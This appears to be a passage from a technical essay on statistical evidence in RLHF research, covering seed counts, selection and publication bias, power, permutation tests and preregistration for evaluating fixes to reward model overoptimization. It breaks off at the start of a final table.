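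The other experiments give some further support for GRM. It did better than the ordinary reward model in six comparisons, covering two model sizes, noisy labels, best-of-n and PPO. But the PPO experiments reused the reward models from best-of-n, so the six results come from only three separately trained pairs of models. If GRM had no effect, it would still win all three about one time in eight. The main PPO comparison also used no KL penalty for any method, so it doesn't show whether GRM would beat an ordinary reward model with a well-chosen penalty.

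The team tested several versions of GRM on RewardBench, and their accuracy is better evidence, at least about the reward models themselves. With 7-billion-parameter models and 40,000 training pairs, four versions scored between 77.8 and 78.6, while an ordinary reward model scored 68.2 and the three other methods scored between 62.8 and 72.1. The four versions are not exact repeats because their heads and losses differ, but they were trained separately, and it is hard to attribute such similar scores to a lucky seed.

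The smaller models were less consistent. One 2-billion-parameter version of GRM scored 77.0 on the reasoning questions after training on 40,000 pairs, but 69.3 after training on 400,000. With the same increase in data, a rival method that discourages overconfident predictions rose from 60.2 to 77.4. The extra data could have helped one method and hurt the other, but variation between runs is at least as plausible an explanation. RewardBench's overall score averages four categories, so a 7.7-point change in one category changes the average by 1.9 points. The same GRM version's overall gain with 400,000 pairs was 3.3 points.

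Yang and colleagues could have measured some of this variation without training anything new. They had three ordinary reward models with different seeds, which they used to build the rival ensembles. They could have chosen best-of-n responses with each model separately to get a first estimate of how much the baseline varies.

### When a fix combines several models

Ramé and colleagues trained up to ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy. They then averaged the weights of the best two, the best six and all ten, which produced one model from each set. The larger sets include the smaller ones, so these are not three independent tests of the method.

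The choice of reward models to average could greatly affect what the average rewards. In their simplified model, a feature's weight is the square of the share of averaged models that learned it. Suppose each reward model has an even chance of learning a feature. In about one in nine sets of six, at most one model would have learned it, so its weight would be 0.03 or less. In another one in nine, at least five would have learned it, so its weight would be 0.69 or more.

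The policy trained with six averaged models won 79.4 percent of comparisons against one trained with the best single model, according to a larger language model that had also labeled the training data. This gain was large enough to make chance a less likely explanation. If the win rate had a standard deviation of 5 points across repeated training runs of both policies, the lead over 50 percent would be almost six standard deviations. It would be just under two if the standard deviation were 15 points, which is possible when some baseline runs collapse and others don't.

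Smaller differences in the same experiment need more evidence. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse but gave no higher peak than averaging six. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the last four models were less accurate, but they trained only one policy per average, so an unlucky run would explain the lack of a higher peak just as well. Randomly splitting the ten models into five pairs and training a policy with each pair's average would have shown how much the benefit of averaging two models varies.

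Ahmed and colleagues instead wanted to show that three heads on one network work about as well as three separate models. They averaged three seeds for each method and found similar gold scores. But with so few runs, even a measured difference of zero has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.3 standard deviations in each direction. Showing that two methods differ by less than half a standard deviation would take about 32 runs of each. Their experiment supports the more modest conclusion that the shared-network ensemble avoided the clear decline they saw with a single reward model.

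### The reasons for few runs

Researchers usually cite compute to explain the limits of their experiments, but often the limit is something other than the number of seeds. Ramé and colleagues limited the rival ensemble to two members "for computational reasons", so readers can't compare six averaged models with an ordinary ensemble of six. Yang and colleagues say they used synthetic labels because of cost and didn't test models above 10 billion parameters because of limited compute. Of these three groups, only Wolf and colleagues directly explain a low seed count, attributing the use of four seeds for one recipe to "compute constraints".

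By their figures, one seed of one recipe took about 35 hours on an A100 processor, and scoring the results with the gold model took about 18 more. If the scoring time applies to each seed, the four missing runs would have needed about 212 hours, or nine days on one processor. That is a lot of computing time for a university group, but only about half of the roughly 420 hours already used for each recipe with eight seeds.

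Yang and colleagues could have spent some of their compute on more seeds instead of larger datasets. A 2-billion-parameter reward model took about 30 processor hours to train on 40,000 pairs. If training time grows in proportion to the data, training one model on 400,000 pairs, as they did, took as much compute as training 20 models on the 20,000 pairs used in the overoptimization experiments. Replacing one large run with ten small runs each of GRM and the ordinary reward model would have let them measure the variation behind the best-of-n result. Repeating the PPO experiments would have taken additional compute to train each new policy.

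### Practice by 2026

The best-replicated experiments all date from 2025. Wolf and colleagues did eight full reruns, Banerjee and colleagues used 80 policies per method, and the PBRR study, which did not involve language models, used nine runs per method. Wolf and colleagues nevertheless described three seeds as the number researchers commonly report.

Related work from 2026 ranges from five reward model seeds in *ActiveUltraFeedback* to single runs in the study by Tsai and colleagues. Neither study mainly tested a fix for overoptimization, so they give only a rough idea of current practice. The best studies now repeat more of the pipeline than those of 2023 and 2024, but some still use single runs. The range of tasks has improved less, since no later study in the table used as many as the three in Eisenstein and colleagues' 2023 study.

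## How choosing among runs and papers inflates gains

A reported gain can be too large even when every score is accurate, because researchers often choose which runs, settings and results to report after seeing the scores. This matters more when they repeat training fewer times, because a noisier comparison is more likely to make a method look better by chance.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a team trains one recipe several times and reports the highest score. If scores across runs follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the highest score exceeds the recipe's true average by a predictable amount.

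| Runs to choose from | Average lead of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 $s$ |
| 3 | 0.85 $s$ |
| 5 | 1.16 $s$ |
| 10 | 1.54 $s$ |
| 27 | 2.00 $s$ |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few runs. Going from one run to three adds more than going from three to ten.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for training chat models, gives a real example from supervised fine-tuning. Three seeds of the 70-billion-parameter model averaged 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6 across a set of benchmarks. The best run was 1.1 points above the mean, or 0.85 standard deviations, which matches the table exactly by chance. Five seeds of the 8-billion-parameter model differed by 0.3 points, so choosing the best gained 0.2 over the mean.

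Trying different settings has the same effect as trying different seeds. If a team tries ten configurations of its new method and three of the baseline, then compares the best of each, the new method will come out ahead by about 0.7 standard deviations on average, even if all thirteen are equally good.

This can happen even when a team searches every combination of settings for both methods, because a fix often has a setting that the baseline lacks. Suppose the team tries four KL penalties for the baseline, and tries the fix with the same four penalties and three values of its extra setting. The fix then gets twelve tries to the baseline's four, which raises its expected best score by about 0.6 standard deviations. Matrenok and colleagues avoided this imbalance by searching over 225 models for each method.

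Configurations usually differ in quality as well as luck, so extra tuning can also produce a real improvement that doesn't come from the new idea. *Show Your Work* (2019) warns that researchers can sometimes get better results just by tuning more.

*Tulu 3* lists the settings its team compared when choosing a preference-training method, and some methods got more tries than others. The team tried six settings of a version of direct preference optimization (DPO) that adjusts for response length, two of PPO, two of SimPO and one of ordinary DPO. The length-adjusted version scored highest, at 57.3, compared with 55.7 for the starting model. But its six scores averaged 54.1, below the 55.2 from the single run of ordinary DPO. Training the length-adjusted version for one pass through the data instead of three, with everything else fixed, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. The team tried ordinary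 DPO only with three passes, so a shorter run might have helped it too.

The team took its settings from earlier papers and kept tuning the version that looked most promising. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but it makes the table weak evidence about which method is better.

Differences in compute can also affect which method gets more tries. In a later comparison for *Tulu 3*, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as many machine-hours. The team trained the reward model once, without tuning it, and PPO scored slightly lower than DPO. *Tulu 3* acknowledges that more tuning might have changed the result.

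### When the tries are alike

The figures above assume that the tries are independent. If every pair of tries has a correlation of $\rho$, the average inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated the threshold a lead must meet if a developer privately tested several versions of a model and submitted the best. They studied evaluation noise, treating the models as fixed and the test questions as a sample. Under their assumptions, 27 related versions require the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the related versions are.

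Choosing among similar models limits inflation less than one might expect. When Yang and Chen pooled all the questions from two tests, five fine-tuned versions of one model had a typical correlation of 0.90. For the average of the two test scores, the correlation was only 0.46. The average gives the tests equal weight, and the smaller test, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91 percent of the average's sampling variance. Inflation at a correlation of 0.90 is about a third of what it would be with independent tries, but at 0.46 it is almost three quarters.

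### Checkpoints, penalties and tasks

The choice of checkpoint can change the reported result of a single run. *Probe with Participation Trophies* used random rewards in 96 runs that started from partly trained versions of one model. Of these, 15 ended with at least 50 percent accuracy on a mathematics test, but 35 reached that level in at least one scheduled evaluation.

If every run had the same chance of success, a team that trained three and reported the best checkpoint from any of them would reach 50 percent about 74 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a team that reported the final checkpoint of one run. The scoring rule also mattered, as all 15 successful runs fell below 50 percent when the scorer required the answer on its own line.

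A team can rule out checkpoint selection by fixing the stopping point. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) evaluated all its reinforcement learning runs after 21,140 steps, rather than choosing checkpoints by validation score, and listed the result for every seed.

The KL penalty is an obvious setting to select when testing fixes to overoptimization. Coste and colleagues report that their main PPO plot shows each method at the penalty that gave it the best final gold score. That penalty was 0.01 for every method with clean labels. With noisy labels, it was 0.1 for averaging and 0.01 for the others.

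Even when every method has the same choice of penalties, the method with noisier scores gains more from choosing. The baseline's score is the mean over five reward models, which averages out much of the randomness in policy training. If the noise is independent across runs, the baseline's standard deviation is about 45 percent of an ensemble's. Choosing the best of four penalties would then raise an ensemble's score by about 1.0 of its own standard deviations, and the baseline's by less than half as much.

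This bias probably added few points, because the PPO seed made little difference. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the selection, since the cautious rules worked at every penalty. But the plot makes every method look easier to use than it is, because developers outside a synthetic experiment have no gold score with which to choose the penalty.

Researchers can also select among tasks and conditions. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that factors other than the quality of its algorithm, including the choice of benchmark, can make a method look better than its rivals. If a team trains a useless fix and a baseline once each on three tasks and emphasizes the task with the largest gain, that gain will average 1.2 standard deviations. A phrase such as "up to 75 percent" also reports the largest of several results.

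*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) shows how much the choice of setting can matter in preference training. It compared two ways of choosing which data to label, an active method and random selection, using online DPO, in which the model trains on preferences among its own responses. The table gives harmlessness win rates in percent, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Judge | Model | Random choice | Active choice | Difference |
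|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | Llama 3B | 86.3 ± 12.4 | 87.5 ± 6.7 | +1.2 |
| Beaver | Qwen 1.7B | 60.2 ± 4.9 | 60.5 ± 6.0 | +0.3 |
| Beaver | Gemma 2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | +21.0 |
| DeBERTa | Llama 3B | 73.7 ± 38.7 | 96.5 ± 0.3 | +22.8 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen 1.7B | 97.9 ± 1.3 | 96.7 ± 1.4 | −1.2 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | +18.5 |

Any one of the three large differences, seen alone, would suggest that active selection helped enormously. But all three have very large spreads. For instance, two runs at about 96 percent and one at about 29 would give the figure of 73.7 ± 38.7. Active selection may prevent such failures, or random selection may have had bad luck, and three seeds are too few to tell which.

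Researchers who run many significance tests can also select the ones that come out significant. With ten independent tests of useless changes at the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40 percent unless the researchers adjust the threshold. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd et al., 2019) found 12 experiments that ran several tests. Six made no adjustment and one made only a partial one.

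### Choosing a model and judging a method

Keeping the best run makes sense when the goal is a good model. The *Tulu 3* team kept the best of its fine-tuning seeds. In the final stage of training, which used verifiable rewards, it evaluated checkpoints every 40 to 100 steps and kept the one that did best on a development set. Developers may also choose for reasons other than the score. The team behind *Olmo 3* (2025), another open family of models, preferred a version that gave shorter answers, even though it did worse on some mathematics tests. Later reinforcement learning worked better from that version.

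The same choice becomes misleading when the winning run serves as evidence for the recipe. Part of the winner's lead is real, because some training runs do produce better models, and part is luck on the test. On average, the real share is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{training}} + \sigma^2_{\text{evaluation}}}.$$

If training and evaluation contributed equally to the spread between the 70-billion-parameter models, about 0.6 of the best one's 1.1-point lead would persist on new questions, and people who download that model would benefit from it. But someone who trains the recipe again should expect about 71.5, the average of the three seeds, so none of the lead is evidence for the recipe.

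Choosing the best seed matters more when the claimed gain is small. The selected model averaged 72.6, 9.0 points above its predecessor, Tülu 2, and seed choice explains little of that gain. Removing one kind of data at a time from the 8-billion-parameter recipe lowered the score by 1.2 to 2.1 points. The full recipe's score was the best of five seeds, which added only 0.2 points. At 70 billion parameters, however, choosing a seed added almost as much as the smallest of these data effects.

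Testing the winner on new questions removes any advantage it got from luck on the old ones. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that once developers reuse test questions during tuning, the winner's score may not predict performance on new ones. When no new questions are available, a statistical correction can help, such as the one proposed in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), which adapts to the amount of selection bias and works however the candidates are related. But correcting for test noise is not a substitute for training with new seeds.

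Leaderboards show this selection problem most clearly, although they rank released models rather than fixes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous responses, and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points. If these margins are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above their average. The paper's simulation is harder to use, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

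Such rankings have weaknesses besides selection. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that a model on another leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three had statistical support, even assuming no selection.

### What a significance threshold does to small gains

Significance tests can inflate published gains. Suppose a study has three runs per arm and the standard deviation between runs is known. The standard error of the gain is then about 0.82 standard deviations, so only gains above 1.6 standard deviations are significant. If the true gain is 0.5 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 3.2.

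Gelman and Carlin (2014) argued in *Beyond Power Calculations* that statistically significant results from small, noisy studies can exaggerate an effect or even give it the wrong sign. They call these Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign) errors, and recommend estimating both errors when designing a study and again after collecting the data. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) applied this idea to natural language processing experiments and found that severe exaggeration was likely when power was low.

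The next table shows what happens to a true gain of 0.5 standard deviations.

| Runs per arm | Smallest significant gain | Power | Average exaggeration when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.60 $s$ | 9% | 3.9 times |
| 10 | 0.88 $s$ | 20% | 2.3 times |
| 30 | 0.51 $s$ | 49% | 1.4 times |
| 63 | 0.35 $s$ | 80% | 1.1 times |

With three runs per arm, about one significant result in 19 would also point the wrong way. But if the true gain is as large as 3 standard deviations, three runs per arm detect it 96 percent of the time and exaggerate it by only about 3 percent. Selecting for significance therefore gives little reason to doubt a fix that reliably prevents collapse, but a lot of reason to doubt one that improves the gold score slightly.

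Most of the mitigation papers report no significance test, but selection can still inflate their gains. Suppose a team trains each recipe once and writes a paper only if the fix scores higher. If the true gain is 0.5 standard deviations, the reported gain will average 1.3, or 2.7 times the true value. A fix with no effect will score higher half the time, with an average reported gain of 1.1.

How many published fixes work also depends on how many of the tested ideas were good. Suppose researchers test 100 fixes with three runs per arm, and 20 of the fixes have a true gain of 0.5 standard deviations while the other 80 do nothing. About two of the real fixes and two of the useless ones will show significant gains. If only these four were published, half of the reported gains would be false. If the 20 real fixes each had a gain of 3 standard deviations, about 19 of them would show significant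 gains, along with about two useless ones.

### Which results get published

The calculations above assume that failed comparisons go unpublished. Some evidence supports this assumption, but most of it comes from outside RLHF.

The most direct evidence from machine learning concerns models that solve the equations of fluid flow. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarizes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that compared such models with standard numerical methods. Of these articles, 93 percent claimed that their models did better, and 79 percent of those claims relied on weak baselines. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. The high success rate could also mean that the new methods are good, but the weak baselines make that explanation much less likely.

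The same 2026 paper cites evidence on the publication step from psychology, where Scheel and colleagues compared ordinary articles with studies that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Positive results appeared in 96 percent of 152 ordinary articles and 44 percent of 71 studies with guaranteed publication. Selective publication may not explain all of this very large gap, because researchers weren't assigned to the two formats at random and may have used the second for riskier ideas.

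Reviewers' preferences may also inflate published gains. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, argue that leading conferences undervalue experiments that neither prove a theorem nor improve an application, which discourages researchers from submitting them. A careful study showing that a fix for overoptimization makes no difference would be one such experiment. Their paper is a proposal based on experience, and it doesn't measure how often reviewers reject null results.

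Limited compute also encourages selective reporting, even among honest researchers. After a failed comparison, a team must decide whether to use more compute to establish that the fix does nothing or to try another idea. A large gain can look convincing after three runs, but a convincing null result takes many. Companies also have no obligation to publish their internal experiments. Verma, whose book covers verifiable rewards, describes the field's published record as "the small fraction of runs that worked" and documents failed runs partly for that reason.

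None of these sources measures publication bias in RLHF, and no one knows how many failed fixes for overoptimization researchers never wrote up. Researchers do report some unfavorable results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* states one in its title, and Eisenstein and colleagues described the errors their ensembles didn't fix. The evidence supports some caution about small gains across the field, but it doesn't show that any particular team withheld a result.

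### Whether later papers correct the errors

One reply is that later researchers will use a fix as a baseline if it becomes popular, and an inflated gain should disappear when they rerun it. *Show Your Work* cites several reexaminations of leading methods, from before RLHF became common, which found that competing methods performed similarly and that none clearly beat even the baselines.

Eisenstein and colleagues, and later Banerjee and colleagues, found weaker benefits from reward model ensembles than Coste and colleagues had first reported, while Sun and colleagues confirmed that averaging helps in best-of-n sampling. Readers now have a better estimate than the first paper could give them. But ensembles are unusually easy to replicate and attracted attention early, and a less popular fix may never be tested a second time.

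When a rerun does happen, it may be too small to show whether the fix works. A useless fix that looked good in its first paper would come out ahead again half the time if each recipe were run once more. With three runs per arm, a fix with a true gain of 0.5 standard deviations would reach significance in only about 9 percent of reruns, so a nonsignificant result barely helps distinguish it from a fix that does nothing.

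Later papers also tend to tune baselines less than the new method. In an early comparison, *Tulu 3* tried only two settings for SimPO, and the better one scored 52.9, below the starting model. A reader can't tell from this whether SimPO's earlier results were inflated or whether it needed a better configuration.

Publication can distort the reruns as well. Suppose an old fix and a new one are equally good, a team trains each once, and the paper appears only if the new fix wins. On average, the new fix will score 0.56 standard deviations above its true level and the old one 0.56 below. The paper then replaces the old fix's inflated score with one that is too low, and reports an inflated score for the new fix. If five such papers in a row each beat the fix from the one before, their reported gains would add up to more than 5 standard deviations, even though the fixes were all equally good.

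If selection inflated a method's reported gain, its lead over the original, unmodified baseline should shrink between the paper that introduced it and later papers that use it only for comparison. Readers can check this best when the later paper keeps the same models, data and gold reward model, because otherwise a drop caused by the new setting could be mistaken for evidence of selection.

Studies designed to recheck existing methods provide better corrections, because their results can be published whichever method wins. Hochlehnert and colleagues rechecked reasoning models this way, though without retraining them. A similar audit of overoptimization fixes would require training new reward models and policies for every method, with equal tuning. Researchers could then average the new gains and exclude the original ones, which had already been subject to selection.

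## What evidence a small improvement needs

Readers can trust a claimed gain of 2 points only if the team decided how to measure it before seeing the scores, trained enough independent runs and published the results of all of them. Teams can afford such a study with small models but often not with large ones, so they also need to know what they can claim from fewer runs.

### A protocol for a 2-point gain

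Suppose the fix is a new penalty in the policy's objective. The team first writes down its claim that the penalty raises the win rate against a fixed reference policy on Reddit summaries, with a particular starting model. It also writes down the smallest gain worth having (2 points), the training step at which it will test every policy, and what counts as a collapse, such as a win rate below 25 percent.

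The team then tunes both recipes with the same number of runs and picks one configuration of each. The comparison between them needs new seeds, because each winning configuration probably benefited from some luck in tuning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* chose its settings in a sweep of 1,224 runs with three seeds and used five other seeds in a follow-up. In the sweep, sampling four responses per prompt worked about as often as sampling eight. In the follow-up, sampling four was 13 points ahead, but with five seeds the gap wasn't significant (p = 0.31), and the paper doesn't claim that smaller groups are better in general.

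The fix doesn't change the reward model, so the baseline policy and the policy with the fix can share one. For each pair of policies, the team trains a new reward model, uses it to train both policies, and tests them on the same 1,000 prompts. Each pair gives one measurement, the gain in win rate. The team uses new prompts for each pair, so the spread among the gains includes variation from both testing and training.

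In the earlier examples, reward model effects had a variance of 4 and policy runs a variance of 1 (in squared percentage points), and a reward model's effects on the two recipes had a correlation of 0.8. If the two policies' results differ on 15 percent of prompts, the test adds about 1.5. The variance of one pair's gain is then

$$2 \cdot 4\,(1 - 0.8) + 2 \cdot 1 + 1.5 = 5.1,$$

which is a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. With that spread, a paired t-test needs 12 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gain. That means 12 reward models and 24 policies.

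Testing each pair on 4,000 prompts would reduce the number of pairs needed from 12 to 10. Training a second policy per recipe against each reward model would be worthwhile only if training a reward model took nearly twice as much compute as a policy run. If the fix were an ensemble of five reward models, each pair would need five new ones, or 60 for 12 pairs.

A real team doesn't know these variances and has to estimate the spread from a pilot. If six pilot pairs gave a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the 95 percent interval for the true value would run from 1.4 to 5.5. A cautious team might plan for 3.3 points, the upper limit at 80 percent confidence, which requires 24 pairs. The team should use only the spread from the pilot, since deciding to continue because the gain looks promising is another way of selecting results.

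Wolf and colleagues needed about 53 processor-hours per seed to run and score four rounds of RLHF with small models. If each round takes a quarter of that time, the 12-pair study would take at most about 320 hours, or 13 days on one A100.

### Testing the pairs

Suppose the 12 pairs show gains of −1.6, −0.4, 0.5, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.7, 3.2, 3.8, 4.4 and 5.9 points. The mean gain is 2.1 points.

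A sign-flip permutation test measures how surprising that mean would be if the fix did nothing. In that case, the labels "baseline" and "fix" would be interchangeable within each pair, so the gain of 5.9 could just as easily have been a loss of 5.9. Twelve pairs allow $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ combinations of signs. Of these, 14 give a mean of at least 2.1 and another 14 give −2.1 or lower, so p = 28/4,096, or about 0.007.

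The 95 percent interval for the average gain, from the t-distribution, runs from 0.8 to 3.4 points. So the fix very probably helps, but the study hasn't shown that it helps by 2 points. The paper should report the interval, all 24 win rates and the number of collapses under each recipe. Seeing no collapses is only limited evidence that they are rare. Zero events in 8 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 37 percent, and zero in 32 runs with a rate as high as 11 percent, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates for its own success counts.

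With $n$ pairs, the p-value of a two-sided permutation test can't be lower than $2/2^n$, which it reaches only when every pair differs in the same direction, so five pairs are always too few for significance at the 0.05 level. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained an early and a late checkpoint of one language model with correct rewards, using four seeds. The late checkpoint finished 81 points higher on average and was ahead in all four seeds, but the p-value is still 0.125. A t-test on the same four differences gives about 0.001, but it assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which four numbers can't confirm. In a study this small, a nonsignificant permutation test provides very little information about the size of the effect.

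At the other extreme, the same paper trained a model 32 times on random tokens with a math instruction and 32 times on random tokens alone. The average absolute change in accuracy was 12.6 points with the instruction and 1.1 without it. The change was larger with the instruction in all 32 pairs, which gives the smallest possible p-value, $2/2^{32}$, or about 0.0000000005. Four of the 32 runs with the instruction improved by more than 10 points, compared with none without it, but that difference isn't significant (p = 0.125). The paper therefore concludes that the instruction makes the model change more, but doesn't claim that it makes improvement more frequent.

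### Several tasks

A team that tests its fix on several tasks has several chances to get a lucky result. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false claim at 5 percent or less. The team sorts its $k$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Suppose the p-values are 0.007 for summaries, 0.03 for dialogue and 0.04 for question answering, and the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Summaries pass, but dialogue fails and the procedure ends there. The team therefore can't claim an improvement on question answering either, although 0.04 is below 0.05. If the team had wanted to claim only that the fix works on *all* three tasks, it would have needed no correction. That claim requires every p-value to be below 0.05, and all three are.

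Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of pairs that a permutation test needs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compared random-reward training early and late in a model's development across eight seeds. The later checkpoints did 17 points better, with a gain on every seed, for a p-value of 0.0078. Holm's correction for 12 tests raised this to 0.094, above the 0.05 threshold. Eight pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0078, so no result from them could have survived as the smallest of the 12. Nine pairs would have been enough. For a study that tests three tasks, seven are enough.

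### Claiming that two methods are equally good

Authors often describe a nonsignificant difference as "no difference". To support that claim, they must choose a margin in advance and show that the true difference lies within it. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, which is equivalent to checking that the entire 90 percent confidence interval lies within the margin.

If 12 pairs had a mean gain of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 2.3, the 90 percent interval would run from −0.9 to 1.5. The team could conclude that the recipes differ by less than 2 points, but not that they differ by less than 1. It would need about 45 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of showing a difference below 1 point if the recipes are equal.

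A study too small for this can at least report the smallest effect it could have detected. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) does so for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems, with two runs of plain reinforcement learning and one run of each of several variants that added help such as hints. Plain reinforcement learning raised the score on 87 held-out problems from 0.16 to 0.26 (out of 1). Yang combines the variance between the two plain runs with the error from the limited number of problems, estimates a minimum detectable effect of about 0.03, and bases no claims on smaller differences. The run with hints scored 0.009 and 0.019 above the two plain runs, so the paper doesn't count this as a gain. It also says that whether the model learned physics that carries over to new problems is "neither shown nor excluded".

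This is a good model for small studies, though the 0.03 is probably optimistic. The two plain runs differed by about 0.01, and the published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 from the sampling of problems. Together these give a standard error of about 0.015, so 0.03 is roughly two standard errors. A true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time, and the usual 80 percent power would require an effect of about 0.043. The spread between runs is also very uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for a standard deviation estimated from two runs extends from less than half the estimate to about 32 times it.

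### Cheaper ways to get more runs

Shorter training is the simplest way to save compute. Each main run in *Probe with Participation Trophies* made 500 updates from four responses each, or 2,000 responses, and trained only small added matrices in a 7-billion-parameter model. This made 932 runs feasible. By comparison, Huang and colleagues sampled a million responses per PPO run. To test a fix for overoptimization, though, a run has to be long enough for the policy to start exploiting the reward model, because until then there is no overoptimization to fix.

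Replication also takes less compute with smaller models, and they tend to overoptimize easily, so a fix has more to correct. However, the gain may not carry over to larger models. A reasonable compromise is to run all 12 pairs at a small size and two or three at the largest size the team's compute budget allows, then claim the precise gain only for the small size.

A baseline and a fix can also share their early training. If the team trains one policy halfway and then splits it into two branches, one with the fix, each pair uses a quarter less policy compute, and the branches differ less by chance. This tests the fix only when it begins midway, and the split has to come before exploitation starts. Each pair also needs its own first half, because twelve pairs that branch from one half-trained policy all inherit the same chance effects. The near-copies of Raoof and colleagues had the same problem.

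Stopping early can save more. If a team checks its results halfway and again at the end, and accepts p < 0.05 either time, its false alarm rate rises from 5 to about 8 percent. Requiring p < 0.029 at both checks brings the rate back to 5 percent. A sign-flip test on six pairs can't give a p-value below 0.031, so a team using that test needs more pairs before its first check. It could check after 8 and 16 pairs, for example, and a fix with a large effect would then usually need only eight. Studies that stop early tend to overstate the gain, because a lucky first half makes stopping more likely. Mathieu and colleagues' AdaStop is a ready-made procedure for this kind of testing.

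Pooling existing runs requires no new training, but the runs must be comparable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* pooled 15 fine-tuning runs from the project's history. Six had trained only on examples with written reasoning and averaged 73.6 percent, while nine had trained on other examples afterward and averaged 66.7 percent. A permutation test on the pooled runs gives p = 0.0008. However, the runs also used different versions of the training data, and only three versions included runs of both kinds. Shuffling labels only within each version left just 16 possible arrangements and raised the p-value to 0.125.

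Several groups could avoid this problem by each training both runs in every pair they contribute. If four groups contributed three pairs each, every pair would compare the two recipes under one group's conditions, and all 4,096 sign combinations would remain available. The average gain would also depend less on any one group's code and data, though differences between groups would probably widen the interval.

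### What conferences ask for

The machine learning conference NeurIPS has authors fill in a checklist with each paper. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, traces how its statistical part grew. In 2021 it was a single question about whether authors had reported error bars, for example from repeated runs with different seeds. By 2023 the question also covered statistical significance, and more rules followed. Recht objects to this growth because he thinks machine learning has done better without a statistician's rulebook. But he considers the original question reasonable, and his example of a "wildly variable result" is reinforcement learning in a robot simulator. His case for fewer rules is therefore weakest for reinforcement learning, which RLHF uses.

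The checklist doesn't require authors to repeat a run. The instructions reproduced in the *Paper information checklist* let them answer "no" with a justification, and one sample justification is that error bars would take too much computation. Reviewers see the answers and weigh them with everything else. The 2021 question mentions seeds only as an example, so authors could also answer "yes" with error bars that cover only evaluation noise, like those of Matrenok and colleagues. A more useful question would be which stages of training the authors repeated, and how many times.

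Page limits don't justify leaving runs out. The 2026 NeurIPS template limits papers to nine pages but exempts appendices, where a table of every run would fit. NeurIPS (2026) also gives reviewers separate guidelines for several types of contribution, including "Negative Results" and "Concept & Feasibility". The second is for very original ideas that a single paper can't fully validate. A new kind of fix with one promising run might belong there, although the conference sets a high bar for originality.

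Preregistration means recording predictions and methods of analysis before collecting the data. Teams can do this without a conference's help, and in 2026 some did. Yang registered five predictions about 20 released models before generating any of their answers to 276 contest problems. Four held, and one failed for a single model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* set targets for a stage of reinforcement learning before starting it. Two defects almost disappeared. The third was the model's failure to obey an instruction to reason in English. Its compliance rose by 9.1 points but missed the target, and would have looked like a success if no target had been recorded.

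Registration helps only with the analyses it covers. Yang marks two adjustments as added after seeing the data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* acknowledges that it chose nearly all its tests after looking at the results, so Holm's correction accounts for the tests the paper lists but not for how they were chosen.

### Whether this favors rich laboratories

One objection is that only well-funded laboratories can train 12 pairs of large models, so academic groups would publish much less or stop publishing, and good ideas would reach other researchers later. This is a real drawback. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* could not afford the 11 seeds per recipe needed to detect its largest single-run effect, let alone the 40 needed for an effect half that size.

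That team changed its claims and published anyway. Three runs with different seeds had shown that accuracy was too noisy to interpret, which overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. They turned to measures that hardly varied between seeds, such as the length of the model's reasoning and the language it used. They advise repeating a run before testing variations on a recipe. This is within a small laboratory's budget, and it saves compute that would otherwise go into interpreting noise.

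Not every idea needs 12 pairs. A team can screen ten ideas with one pair each and run the full protocol only on the best, as long as it leaves the screening run out of the final result. Large laboratories would keep their existing advantage in proving small gains with large models, but letting everyone else claim small gains from single runs wouldn't give readers better evidence.

The next table matches claims to the number of independent runs per recipe. In the table, $s$ is the standard deviation between runs, and "detectable" means that an unpaired comparison would find the gain 80 percent of the time.

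| Runs per recipe | Detectable gain | Collapse rate still possible if no run collapses | What the author can say |
|---|---|---|---|
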